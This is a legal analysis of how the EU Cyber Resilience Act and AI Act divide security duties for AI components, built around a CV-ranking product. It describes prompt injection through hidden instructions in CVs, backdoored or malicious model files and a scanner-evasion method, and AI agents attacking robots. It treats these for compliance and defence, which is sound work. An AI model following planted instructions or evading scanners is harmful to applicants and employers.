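If the employer had used the program only through a web page, neither law would generally require a report in January 2027. Any duty to report the same leak would then come only from data protection law and any rules for the companies involved, such as NIS 2.

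### The proposed single entry point

A company may have to report one attack to several authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR, NIS 2 and the financial-sector rules. The proposal is part of the general Digital Omnibus, not the Digital Omnibus on AI. Shortly before 11 September 2026, Addleshaw Goddard described it as still in the legislative process, and the EU does not appear to have adopted it by early December.

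The European Union explains that manufacturers report only once through the platform that ENISA opened in September, but this covers only their CRA reports. The recruitment company cannot use the platform for an AI Act report, and the employer cannot use it to notify the data protection authority.

A shared entry point would save some work, but the reports would remain separate. Addleshaw Goddard expects the different thresholds and deadlines to remain, although the Commission also proposed changing those in the GDPR by extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. The company and the employer would still have to decide separately which rules apply and when each deadline began.

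### Whether AI attack tools undermine the CRA

Fixing vulnerabilities after sale works best if manufacturers can keep up with attackers. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that they no longer can, because AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in products quickly and cheaply. His argument is about attackers using AI, so it applies as much to a camera that contains no AI as to an AI product. His company, Alias Robotics, develops AI tools for attack and defence and would benefit from the changes he recommends.

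According to Mayoral-Vilches, the CRA depends on four unstated assumptions:

1. Finding vulnerabilities is slow work for skilled people.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable vulnerabilities on the day it goes on sale.
3. Exploitation is rare enough to notice as a separate event.
4. Fixes keep pace with the discovery of flaws.

He thinks the CRA can still work if the first assumption fails, because it lets manufacturers deal with the most dangerous flaws first. Failure of the other three is more serious. If an AI agent can find a hidden flaw a week after the conformity assessment, the product becomes easy to attack although nobody has changed it, but its declaration of conformity remains valid.

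#### The evidence on speed

In the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 matched vulnerabilities and exploits, the median time from disclosure to first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about 5 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited by the time of disclosure rose from 19 to 54 percent.

Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges several limits to these figures. They include only exploited vulnerabilities, which are now under 1 percent of all published ones. The zero is partly a rounding effect, because the data records whole days. AI cannot have caused most of the fall, which happened before capable AI agents existed. He found a similar trend in the EU's vulnerability database, but this is a weak second check because 99.8 percent of those records also appear in an American catalogue.

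The figures also measure the first exploit, not the total damage. A patch released a week later is too late for the first victim, but it can still protect thousands of customers who have not yet been attacked. The trend makes fast fixes more valuable.

His evidence on AI's abilities is more dated. In one 2024 experiment, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. Current models are much more capable, so these results probably understate the problem.

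#### The robot tests

Mayoral-Vilches also reports tests in which an AI agent attacked a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, each with and without his company's defensive product. With the product, the share of objectives the agent achieved fell from 79 to 14 percent on the humanoid and from 75 to 8 percent on the mower.

The results suggest that active defence can help, but they are weak evidence against the CRA. The defensive product combines an AI agent with a firewall and other conventional protections, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The undefended robots also had basic flaws. The humanoid's manufacturer had used the same encryption keys for every unit, and the mower had a debugging service that required no login. Products with these flaws would probably fail the CRA's rules on access control and secure default settings, although Mayoral-Vilches calls the undefended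 robots "conformant". The results therefore do not show that a product that met the CRA would quickly become unsafe.

#### What the CRA already requires

Under the CRA, manufacturers must update their risk assessments during the support period and test their products regularly. Orrick reports that under the July guidance, mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough. Manufacturers must review whether new threats or vulnerabilities require new tests, and test more often where the risk is higher. If they have reason to believe that a product no longer meets the requirements, they must correct, withdraw or recall it. Mayoral-Vilches's claim that the CRA has no mechanism for taking attackers' growing abilities into account therefore goes too far.

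His third objection is also weaker than it looks, because constant automated probing does not trigger a CRA report. The manufacturer needs reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw. Authorities could still receive far more reports than they expected, and he may be right that manufacturers will challenge the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

He is more persuasive about oversight. For products with a type-examination certificate, the notified body must follow changes in the state of the art and periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Most AI software will have no notified body, so its manufacturer alone decides whether better attack tools make the old tests inadequate.

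Mayoral-Vilches recommends continuous assessment by AI agents and an official, regularly updated description of what attackers can do. Requiring defensive agents would be premature, partly because, as he accepts, an agent gives attackers another target. The official description is the better idea, and standards bodies or ENISA could provide it without any change to the CRA. The description would give the recruitment company a reason to replace the hidden instructions in its 500 test CVs when AI tools become able to write better ones.

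## Who is responsible for an AI component built into another product

The recruitment company can test its program against every new kind of hidden instruction, but it did not train the model that processes them. It downloaded the model from one company, runs it with another company's software library, and could instead rent the same model as an online service. Both laws place most duties on the company that sells the finished product under its own name. The suppliers' duties have more gaps, so the recruitment company cannot always make a supplier explain or fix a flaw for which the recruitment company is itself responsible.

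### Five parties and their duties

The table follows the supply chain of the recruitment program. It covers the case where the model is general-purpose and the suppliers charge for their components, because lighter rules can apply to free and open-source components.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A manufacturer's duties for the weights, if weights count as software | Information for integrators (Article 53); security of the model if it poses systemic risk (Article 55); a written agreement with the integrator (Article 25) |
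| Independent hosting service | None for the service, though perhaps for a client library | A written agreement with the integrator; the developer's duties too if it trained the model |
| Seller of the software library | A manufacturer's duties for the library, including information for integrators | A written agreement with the integrator |
| Recruitment company (integrator) | A manufacturer's duties for the whole product | A provider's duties for the high-risk system |
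| Employer (business customer) | None | A deployer's duties, such as human oversight and keeping logs |

Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and their providers can have different duties. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues warn that small companies and non-specialists may find such chains of responsibility difficult to understand. A small integrator has to work out its suppliers' legal roles as well as its own, because a supplier's role determines what the integrator can demand from it.

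### The integrator and the finished product

The CRA's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name, so a payroll firm that puts its own brand on a recruitment program written by another company and sells it is a manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act also makes the firm the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, although the article allows a contract to allocate the duties differently.

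The CRA leaves much less room to shift responsibility by contract. In the March *CRA draft guidance*, the Commission wrote that manufacturers cannot shift cybersecurity risks, or the responsibility for them, onto users or other companies. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to depart from only two rules in Annex I, on secure default settings and free security updates, and only for a tailor-made product. Even if the recruitment company's sales contract makes employers responsible for hidden instructions in CVs, the company still has to answer to the authorities for its product's security.

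The Commission distinguishes the integrator's risk assessment from its due diligence. The risk assessment also covers dangers outside the product, such as a power cut at a data centre. The integrator does not have to prevent the power cut, but its product must stay secure when one happens. Due diligence covers the components inside the product. The integrator determines what the product needs from each component, then checks that the component provides it, more thoroughly where the risk is higher.

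The European Commission explains that a manufacturer may integrate a component that has no CE marking, and does not have to bring it into line with Annex I first, as long as the component does not compromise the product. CMS writes that a manufacturer is liable for third-party components "as for its own software", which is right about the finished product but too strict about the components themselves.

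#### Components that a company sells separately

The seller of the software library is itself a manufacturer, with its own risk assessment, support period and declaration of conformity. Annex II of the CRA also requires it to give integrators the information they need to meet the essential requirements and write their technical documentation. For a library that runs models, this should include which file formats the library can open safely and how to disable the others. The rules on automatic updates do not apply to products intended mainly as components, so the recruitment company has to pass the library's security updates on to its customers.

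The integrator can rely on the declaration and documentation of a component that bears the CE marking. If somebody finds a flaw in the component, its maker must deal with it, while the integrator informs its own users and protects them in the meantime. If the CRA does not cover the component, or its maker sold it before the CRA applied, the integrator may have to switch off the affected function, replace the component or write a patch. Many AI components will be in this position in early 2028. The integrator may have to take the same steps when a component's support period ends before the product's.

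The recruitment company could also become a component supplier. Orrick reports that under the final guidance, a module a manufacturer offers separately is a product in its own right. If the company licensed its CV reader to other makers of HR software, it would owe them the same information it expects from the seller of the library.

Employers have no duties under the CRA, but it matters to public employers because Article 5 requires member states to ensure that public procurement takes account of a product's compliance, including the manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities. A city council buying the recruitment program could reasonably ask who would repair the model.

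### What due diligence on a model can consist of

The European Commission lists checks on components that an integrator can choose from according to the risk. They include looking at a component's CE marking, update history, known vulnerabilities and support period, assessing its maker's security, and running additional tests. The list suits ordinary software better than models. Developers often publish a set of weights once and never update it, and public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in the software around models rather than in what the models have learned.

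#### Origin

More than one organisation may have trained an AI model before it is built into a product. Garberding (2026), in *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*, gives the example of a company whose product contains a start-up's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. The company depends on both Meta's training and the start-up's, and either could have introduced a backdoor.

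The company should therefore identify the original developer and everyone who changed the model afterwards. A matching hash would only prove that the company received the start-up's file. It has to rely on the start-up's account of the training data. If the start-up cannot explain where the data came from, the company may be better off fine-tuning Meta's original model itself.

#### File scanning

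Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. CMS cites three findings about this danger without naming the researchers, and its summary is more alarming than the original reports.

The software security company JFrog examined Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models. One opened a connection that would have let an outsider control the user's computer. The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, and JFrog thought the model's creators might be researchers.

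CMS also mentions about 350,000 "unsafe or suspicious findings", a figure from Protect AI, a company that scans files for Hugging Face. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned more than 1.4 million repositories and flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Scanners also flag legitimate code that an attacker could misuse, so the number of malicious models was probably far smaller.

The third finding is a way to evade the scanners. The security company ReversingLabs described it in February 2025 and named it "nullifAI". Two models on Hugging Face had files compressed in an unusual format, and the site's scanner did not flag them. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a real attack, and Hugging Face removed them within a day.

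These reports show that the attack works and that a clean scan does not prove a file safe, but they are all more than a year old and do not establish how many companies opened a malicious file. An integrator can accept only formats that cannot contain code, or first open the file on an isolated computer. Either precaution takes little effort, so skipping both would be hard to defend.

#### Testing

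No file scanner can find a backdoor in the weights, so the integrator also has to test how the model behaves. The recruitment company could add suspicious phrases to ordinary CVs and check whether any phrase changes the ranking. This test will miss a backdoor triggered by a phrase the testers did not try. The Commission's list of checks also includes sandboxing, which limits the harm from a missed backdoor by running the component where it can do little damage.

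Tests of a hosted model become outdated whenever the supplier changes it. The company could rank the same 50 CVs every night and suspend the service if the results suddenly shift. This would catch an obvious change, but probably not a new weakness that ordinary CVs do not trigger.

#### Contract terms

The draft guidance lists evidence that an integrator can reuse when it checks a cloud supplier. This includes proof that the supplier meets NIS 2 or the financial sector's resilience rules, European cybersecurity certificates, and conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. Most of this evidence concerns the supplier's organisation, including how it controls access to its servers, and does not show whether its model would follow instructions hidden in a CV.

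The Commission also suggests writing security guarantees into the service agreement, including an assurance that the supplier handles vulnerabilities adequately. For a hosted model, the integrator should try to get:

- advance notice of new model versions, and the right to stay on the old one while it tests
- a date before which the supplier will not retire the model
- a contact for reporting attacks, with a deadline for the first reply
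- access to the relevant logs within hours of an incident, because the CRA's early warning is due within 24 hours.

A large customer can negotiate these terms, but a company with 20 employees will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract. Its due diligence may then consist mostly of choosing between suppliers.

### The same model obtained in three ways

As CMS says, a business is the manufacturer whether it uses a commercial API or an open model. CMS concludes that the choice makes little legal difference, but it does affect how much of the model belongs to the product. The recruitment company could obtain the same ranking model in three ways.

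A company that sells CV-ranking software could buy the model as a file and run it itself. The model is then a component of the product. The company can run any test it likes, fine-tune the model and keep using the same version for years. But it cannot tell from the weights why the model ranks one CV above another, and it usually does not have the original training data.

**The company could call an independent supplier's service.** The service is then outside the product, but the company has to treat it much like a component. In the draft's example, an e-reader keeps customers' books with an outside storage service. The maker has to protect the connection, for instance with authentication and encryption, and describe its reliance on the service in the technical documentation.

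The Commission wrote in the draft that a major change to such a service should not count as a substantial modification of the product, because the manufacturer is not responsible for the service. Manufacturers are only "encouraged" to ensure that suppliers keep them informed. After a change, the manufacturer may have to revise its risk assessment, strengthen its own controls or find another supplier.

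The company could have the model hosted under its own responsibility. A contractor would build the ranking service to the company's specifications and run it, and the company would own the software. The service would be remote data processing, so the essential requirements would apply to it directly. The company would need a contract that lets it order a repair at any time, because the authorities would hold it responsible for the software even though the contractor runs it.

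| | Purchased file | Independent service | Service built for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position under the CRA | Component of the product | Outside the product, but subject to similar due diligence | Part of the product, with the model as a component |
| What the integrator can inspect | The file and the model's behaviour, but seldom the training data | Only the answers and the supplier's documents | The service's code and settings, and the model as with a purchased file |
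| What the integrator can do about a flaw | Retrain or replace the model | Filter inputs and outputs, restrict the model's access, or change supplier | Order a repair, or retrain or replace the model |
| Who decides when the model changes | The integrator | The supplier, unless the contract says otherwise | The integrator |
| Does the integrator answer for something it can neither inspect nor fix? | Partly: it can correct bad behaviour but may never find the cause | Yes: the whole model | Partly, as with a purchased file |

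The integrator has the least control over the model when it uses an independent service, and in that case the CRA does not require anyone to secure the model itself. The recruitment company still has to make its own program safe to use with the model. If the model is a purchased file or a service built for the integrator, at least one company has to secure it as part of a product.

### Reporting a flaw to the component's maker

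Under Article 13(6) of the CRA, an integrator that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the integrator develops a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. The purpose is to let other users of the component benefit from the discovery.

The Commission's draft guidance limits this duty to flaws in the version of the component that the integrator uses, and excludes flaws that arise from combining the component with other code. The duty also does not apply when a component has no maintainer. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the final guidance, an integrator does not have to report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, and that it should use the maintainer's own reporting channel where one exists.

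These limits are hard to apply to a model. For example, the recruitment company's model follows the forged note from the head of human resources. Because the company fine-tuned the model, it should first test the same note on the original weights. If the original model does not follow the note, the company probably caused the weakness itself and has nothing to report. If the original also follows it, the flaw is in the component. The developer knows that language models can follow hidden instructions, but it may not know about this particular flaw, so the company should report it.

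An integrator does not have to report flaws to the maintainer of an open-source component if it has created its own version and no longer relies on the maintainer for updates. A fine-tuned model resembles such a version. But if the recruitment company intends to adopt the developer's next release, it still relies on the developer and should report flaws to it.

Sharing a fix can also be difficult. If the company retrains its model to ignore the forged notes, the new weights may also contain memorised details from applicants' CVs, so the company should not send them to the developer. A description of the attack and a set of invented examples would give the developer most of what it needs, and the CRA allows documentation instead of code.

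It is unclear whether the duty covers an independent model service. Article 13(6) refers to components integrated in the product, and the Commission describes such services only as "similar to" components. The recruitment company should report the flaw anyway, since only the supplier can retrain the model.

#### When attackers are already using the flaw

Reports to the authorities follow a separate rule. If attackers exploit a flaw in a component that is itself on the market, the European Commission expects both the product's manufacturer and the component's maker to notify the authorities. Addleshaw Goddard adds that under the final guidance, an integrator must notify only if attackers have exploited the flaw in its own product. For example, if 200 products contain the same flawed model and attackers have exploited the flaw in three of them, only the makers of those three have to notify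 as integrators.

An independent model service is not a product, so its supplier does not have to report the attack under the CRA. The recruitment company would report it instead, and it can describe what happened in its program but not why the model followed the attacker's instructions. Without the supplier's help, the company's final report may contain little about the cause.

### What the AI Act requires suppliers to share

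#### Written agreements under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. This applies to suppliers of tools, services and components as well as models, so it covers both the hosting service and the seller of the library. The requirement takes effect with the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems.

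This is more useful to the recruitment company than anything in the CRA, because it binds the independent service too. The company could ask for the results of the supplier's tests against hidden instructions, or for a test account to run its own attacks on. However, the article does not set a minimum for what the supplier must provide, and does not clearly rule out a standard contract that nobody negotiated. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small companies most.

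Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the original provider must cooperate with a company that takes over its role, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. When an AI system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, the product's maker is the provider if it sells the component with the product under its own name. Under both laws, the company that puts its name on the finished product is thus usually responsible.

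#### Model information under Article 53

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. Annex XII lists the minimum content, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, the format and maximum length of its inputs, the technical means needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice also agreed to answer integrators' further questions, normally within 14 days.

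The list does not include known weaknesses, security tests or retirement dates, but the documentation must also enable integrators to understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations under the AI Act. The recruitment company can use this requirement to ask about poisoned data and adversarial examples, because Article 15 requires the company to address them. The maker of an email assistant that is not high-risk has a weaker claim, because most of its security duties come from the CRA, and Article 53 does not oblige model providers to help anyone comply with the CRA. The maker also cannot rely on Article 25, which covers only high-risk systems.

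#### Model security under Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as the recruitment company's small model needed.

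The security duty in Article 55 is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised access to the model. A recital mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and recommends protecting the weights, servers and datasets. This benefits an integrator indirectly, since an attacker who breaks into the supplier's servers could tamper with every product that calls the model. But the results of the simulated attacks go into documentation for the authorities, and the Act does not give integrators a right to see them.

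### What a bill of materials records about a model

A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps a company find out which of its products contain a faulty component. Garberding uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 that let attackers run their own code through a Java logging library. Millions of systems used the library, many of them indirectly, and companies without a list of components had to search for it product by product.

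An ordinary SBOM entry contains a component's name, version and supplier, and its relationship to other components. For a model, this identifies the file but not how anyone made it. Two formats add the missing information:

- **CycloneDX ML-BOM**, from the security organisation OWASP, has included machine learning since June 2023. It can record a model's architecture, its training configuration, references to its datasets, performance figures, and bias and safety considerations.
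- **SPDX 3.0**, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since April 2024. They cover training methods, data handling, known limitations and energy consumption.

A correctly formatted record can still contain nonsense. Garberding used an OWASP tool to generate a record for Llama 3.1. The name, version and licence were usable, but the record lists two datasets called "for" and "an", and gives the model's technical limitations as "of Liability". The tool had apparently picked up fragments of other text, including a legal disclaimer. An authority that only checked whether the fields were filled in would have missed these errors.

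#### Whether the CRA requires a machine-learning version

The CRA requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a commonly used, machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies. The Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents further but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The CRA does not mention a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), but CMS thinks manufacturers will "presumably" need one in practice.

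The CRA defines a component as software or hardware, so whether the SBOM must list a model depends partly on whether weights are software, which is unsettled. A careful manufacturer will list the model anyway. If the developer announces a backdoor in version 2.1, the recruitment company has to know which of its releases contain that version, or it cannot handle the vulnerability as Annex I requires. To find those releases, it needs the model's name, exact version, source and hash, as well as the original model it was fine-tuned from. The CRA does not require an SBOM to include bias figures or energy consumption, though these are useful for other purposes.

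A model behind an independent service is not contained in the product, so it fits poorly into an SBOM. The description of the service in the technical documentation can partly replace an SBOM entry, but software cannot search it as easily.

Integrators also have no general right to see a supplier's SBOM, because the CRA lets manufacturers decide whether to share theirs with users. Market surveillance authorities can request SBOMs to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. They could then find that hundreds of products rely on the same model, but only if the manufacturers listed it in their SBOMs.

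### Whether suppliers or integrators should have more duties

The debate over who should be responsible for a model predates both laws. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 other signatories argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They thought that some risks arise during development and that integrators cannot remove them later. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and wanted codes of conduct for the underlying models instead of binding rules. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are a compromise between these positions.

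The trade association Digitaleurope took up a similar question in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025). It wanted general-purpose cloud services to stay outside the product unless the cloud provider had developed them specifically for it. The Commission largely agreed in its draft guidance, and the consultancy Thomas Murray reports that the final version still distinguishes a product's own remote processing from third-party dependencies that need due diligence. Digitaleurope's members include large cloud companies that benefit from this distinction, but it also follows from the wording of the CRA.

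#### The argument from repair

The case for giving suppliers more duties is that they can repair the model. According to Garberding, guardrails such as input filters take hours to add but treat only the symptoms of a flaw in an AI system. Fine-tuning takes days and reduces the risk, while full retraining takes weeks or months and might remove it. An integrator that calls an independent service can usually only add guardrails. If 500 integrators each spend a week on a filter against the same attack, they spend about ten years of working time in total on a problem that the supplier could have reduced for all of them at once.

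This argument is strong for hosted models but weaker for purchased model files, which integrators can retrain or replace. It also depends on a fix being available. Nobody has fully solved prompt injection, so suppliers could not comply with a law that required them to eliminate it. They can, however, disclose which attacks still work.

#### The argument from use

Integrators know what the model does in their product. A weakness that is harmless in one product can be dangerous in another, such as a program that reads strangers' CVs and can send email. A supplier cannot judge that danger for thousands of customers. The integrator can also remove it without changing the model, by taking away the model's access to email. If the supplier were responsible for the outcome, the integrator would have less reason to do this.

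Like integrators, the supplier of a hosted model knows something about how people use it, because its servers process every request. To the extent that its contracts and data protection law allow it to inspect those requests, the supplier could notice the same forged note arriving through 50 different customers before any of them did.

#### Dividing the duties

The better solution is to keep the integrator responsible for the product and give suppliers stronger duties to inform and assist. Suppliers that offer a model for integration should have to disclose known weaknesses, announce changes and retirements in advance, accept vulnerability reports and help during an incident. They can meet these duties without knowing how each customer uses the model. The CRA already requires makers of separately sold components to provide security information to integrators, so the main gap is in models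 offered as independent services.

Suppliers might respond by banning recruitment and other sensitive uses in their terms, which would leave integrators with fewer models to choose from. That would hurt integrators, especially small companies. Still, an integrator is better off learning before launch that a supplier will not support its product than finding out during an attack.

Graux and colleagues recommend joint guidance from the supervisory authorities in the short term and, later, light amendments to clarify the different roles. Guidance could explain what a written agreement under Article 25 should contain, but only an amendment could impose new CRA duties on independent services. The Commission must evaluate the CRA by 11 December 2030, three years after its main duties begin. Until legislators amend the CRA, the maker of an ordinary email assistant can get this help from an independent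 model service mainly by negotiating for it.

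## How the two laws treat open-source AI

The recruitment company can bargain with suppliers it pays, but it downloaded its ranking model for free, without a contract, from a developer who may not know the company exists. Both laws reduce or remove the duties of people who publish open-source software, since a volunteer who had to carry out a conformity assessment would probably stop publishing. But the two laws define open source differently, so a model can qualify under only one of them.

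### When free software is commercial

The CRA covers open-source software only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 18, this depends on whether the publisher makes money from the software, not on who paid for its development or how often new releases come out. The European Commission illustrated this test at length in its March draft, and Orrick's summary of the July guidance suggests that the main rules remain.

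| What the publisher does | Commercial supply? |
|---|---|
| Charges for the software or for some of its features | Yes |
| Offers a free "community" version beside a paid one | Only the paid version |
| Gives away an app that sells other things, such as a free VPN with paid extra servers | Yes |
| Makes users hand over personal data for advertising | Yes |
| Sells optional training or support separately | No |
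| Sells an edition that includes support | Usually |
| Adds a donation link | No, even if donations exceed costs |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Yes |
| Takes a company's money to add a feature, then publishes the result for everyone | No |
| Earns money as a non-profit and spends it all, after costs, on its non-profit aims | No |

Recital 15 of the CRA lists donations above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, but it also exempts donations accepted without the intention of making a profit, and the Commission gives more weight to the exemption. Under the draft, individuals who sell support together with their software also stay outside the CRA if the price only covers their costs, which can include reasonable living expenses.

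The test applies to whoever publishes the software and controls its releases. People who contribute code to somebody else's project have no CRA duties for it, even if they have permission to change the code directly.

### What a steward owes

A company or foundation can have duties for software it gives away. The CRA calls it an "open-source software steward" if it systematically supports particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps that software viable. An individual cannot be a steward. In one of the draft's examples, a company is the steward of a free JavaScript library that it publishes and also builds into its own paid products.

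Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with market surveillance authorities. It does no conformity assessment and may not use the CE marking. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, reduces most of this to publishing a policy, providing a contact point for vulnerability reports and answering the authorities' questions.

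An open-source steward's reporting duties depend on the kind of support it gives a project. A foundation that only manages a project's name, events and donations has no reporting duties. If it also runs the project's servers, it must report severe incidents there that affect the software's security, such as a break-in that lets an attacker replace a model's files. A steward whose engineers help to develop the software must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities. These duties should start on 11 December 2027, because Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets them out, is not among the provisions that apply early.

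Companies often sell one edition of a program and give another away, and it is unclear whether such a company can be a steward. Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act : première échéance au 11 septembre* (2026), a review for the French site LinuxFr.org, compares the English and French versions of the definition. In English, a steward is a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which might exclude any company that manufactures anything. In French, it is a legal person other than *the* manufacturer, which excludes only the maker of the same product. The Commission's July guidance lets one company be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. Fermigier thinks this goes further than either version allows. That seems slightly overstated for the French text, because the Commission treats the two editions as different products. But he is right that companies are relying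 on a non-binding document that the Commission can revise.

### The AI Act's three exemptions

| What somebody releases as open source | What the exemption removes | When it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (Article 2) | The whole AI Act | The system is high-risk, involves a banned practice or has transparency duties |
| Tool or component, other than a general-purpose model (Article 25) | The written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | The supplier monetises the component |
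| General-purpose model (Articles 53 and 54) | Technical documentation, information for integrators, and the EU representative that non-EU providers otherwise need | The model poses systemic risk, the developer monetises it, or the licence or published information falls short |

The AI Act's exemption for open-source AI systems removes very few obligations, although it looks like the broadest of the Act's open-source exemptions. It doesn't cover high-risk uses, banned practices or transparency duties, which make up nearly everything the Act regulates in AI systems. An open-source chatbot still has to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and an open-source tool that ranks CVs is still high-risk.

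inno3's *Open Source and AI*, by a French consultancy, also calls the exclusion of open systems largely formal. Its reason is that developers must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those duties apply to general-purpose models rather than to systems, so the conclusion is right but the reason belongs to a different exemption. For models, the exemption has some value, because it spares the developer two sets of documents. The cost falls on integrators, who would have received one of them.

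A recital to the AI Act excludes components from the open-source exemptions if they are sold or otherwise monetised, including through paid support, but makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow optional paid services alongside a free model, as long as users can get the full model without buying them.

### Whether an open-weight model is open source

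#### Weights without training code or data

The CRA counts software as open source only if it has a free licence and its source code is "openly shared". Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025) reports that lawmakers added those two words deliberately, after checking with community members that the wording would do no unintended harm. The words exclude software whose source code only paying customers can see, even if it has a standard open-source licence.

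A developer may publish a model's weights under a permissive licence but withhold the training code and data. If the weights alone are not software, the CRA does not cover them, so its definition of open-source software is irrelevant. If they are software, it is hard to say what their source code is.

A model's source code could mean its weights. Programmers usually think of source code as the form in which they prefer to make changes, and people who adapt a model nearly always start from its weights, as the recruitment company did. Source code could also mean the training code and data. On this view, the weights resemble a compiled program, because a computer produced them from something else and nobody can read them. The draft guidance treats access to source code as necessary because people cannot otherwise modify or meaningfully reuse software. That favours treating the weights as source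 code, since thousands of people modify and reuse open weights without seeing the training data.

Treating a model as open source when only its weights are published suits the CRA's purpose reasonably well, because integrators can repair a model from its weights even if they never find the cause of the fault. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has a separate, stricter definition for AI that requires the training code and a detailed description of the data, though not always the data itself. A developer that publishes these has a much stronger claim to open-source treatment under the CRA than one that publishes only weights.

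Software that is free of charge but doesn't meet the definition is not automatically commercial, but its publisher loses the protection of recital 18 and cannot be a steward. A company that gave such a model away as part of its business might then have all the duties of a manufacturer, whereas a steward needs little more than a security policy.

The AI Act is easier to apply. A general-purpose model qualifies as open-source if its weights and information about its architecture and use are public under a suitable licence, even if its training code and dataset are not. inno3 objects that this minimal definition does not ensure that others can reproduce the model. That is a fair criticism of the word "open", and it also matters for security, because outsiders cannot search unpublished data for signs of poisoning.

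#### Licences that restrict use

Many model licences forbid certain uses. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 includes an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Other developers allow their models to be used only for research.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines state that a model does not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence restricts it to research, bans commercial use or limits the number of users. The Commission accepts a few narrow safety terms if they are proportionate and do not discriminate. Llama 3.1's user limit therefore disqualifies it, regardless of its acceptable-use policy.

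The CRA requires a licence with "all rights" to use, modify and redistribute the software freely. The Commission's draft does not name acceptable licences, but it requires that users be able to use the code "without undue restriction". A licence that bans commercial use almost certainly fails this test. A ban on building weapons is harder to judge, because the word "undue" leaves room for it, but the draft also relies on the traditional understanding of open source, which allows no restrictions on purpose. The safest way for a developer to qualify for the CRA's lighter rules is to use a standard open-source licence and put the safety advice in the documentation.

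### Three releases

Each of these releases is a small general-purpose model with a standard open-source licence. The table assumes that weights can count as open-source software.

| Release | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A university's model, published with its code | No duties for a one-off release, a steward's duties if the university keeps supporting it for commercial use | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
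| A company's free model that promotes its paid service | Probably a steward's duties | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| A volunteer's fine-tuned version | None | Usually none |

#### The university's model

A research group that uploads a model with a paper and moves on to the next project is not a steward, because it gives no sustained support. If the group releases new versions for years and companies come to depend on them, its university probably becomes a steward. Charging companies for the model would normally make the university a manufacturer, but the rule for non-profits may prevent that. The Commission illustrates this rule with a free browser that earns money from search engines for a non-profit organisation.

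The AI Act's exclusion for scientific research probably does not help the university, because anyone can build a public download into a product. The university could also argue that it does not act commercially and so has not placed the model on the market. That argument is risky because the July 2025 guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

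#### The company's free model

A company might give away a small model so that developers get used to it and later pay for a larger one on its servers. This is a business strategy, but the CRA's test is whether the company monetises the software. In the draft's examples of commercial supply, users buy goods through a free marketplace app or extra servers through a free VPN. Users don't buy anything through a file of weights, so the model is closer to another example, in which the seller of an operating system publishes free libraries for its users and is only the libraries' steward.

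The result could change if the company wraps the model in a free app with a button for upgrading to the paid service. The app would then closely resemble the VPN, and the company would be its manufacturer. The company would also be a manufacturer if it released security fixes only to paying customers.

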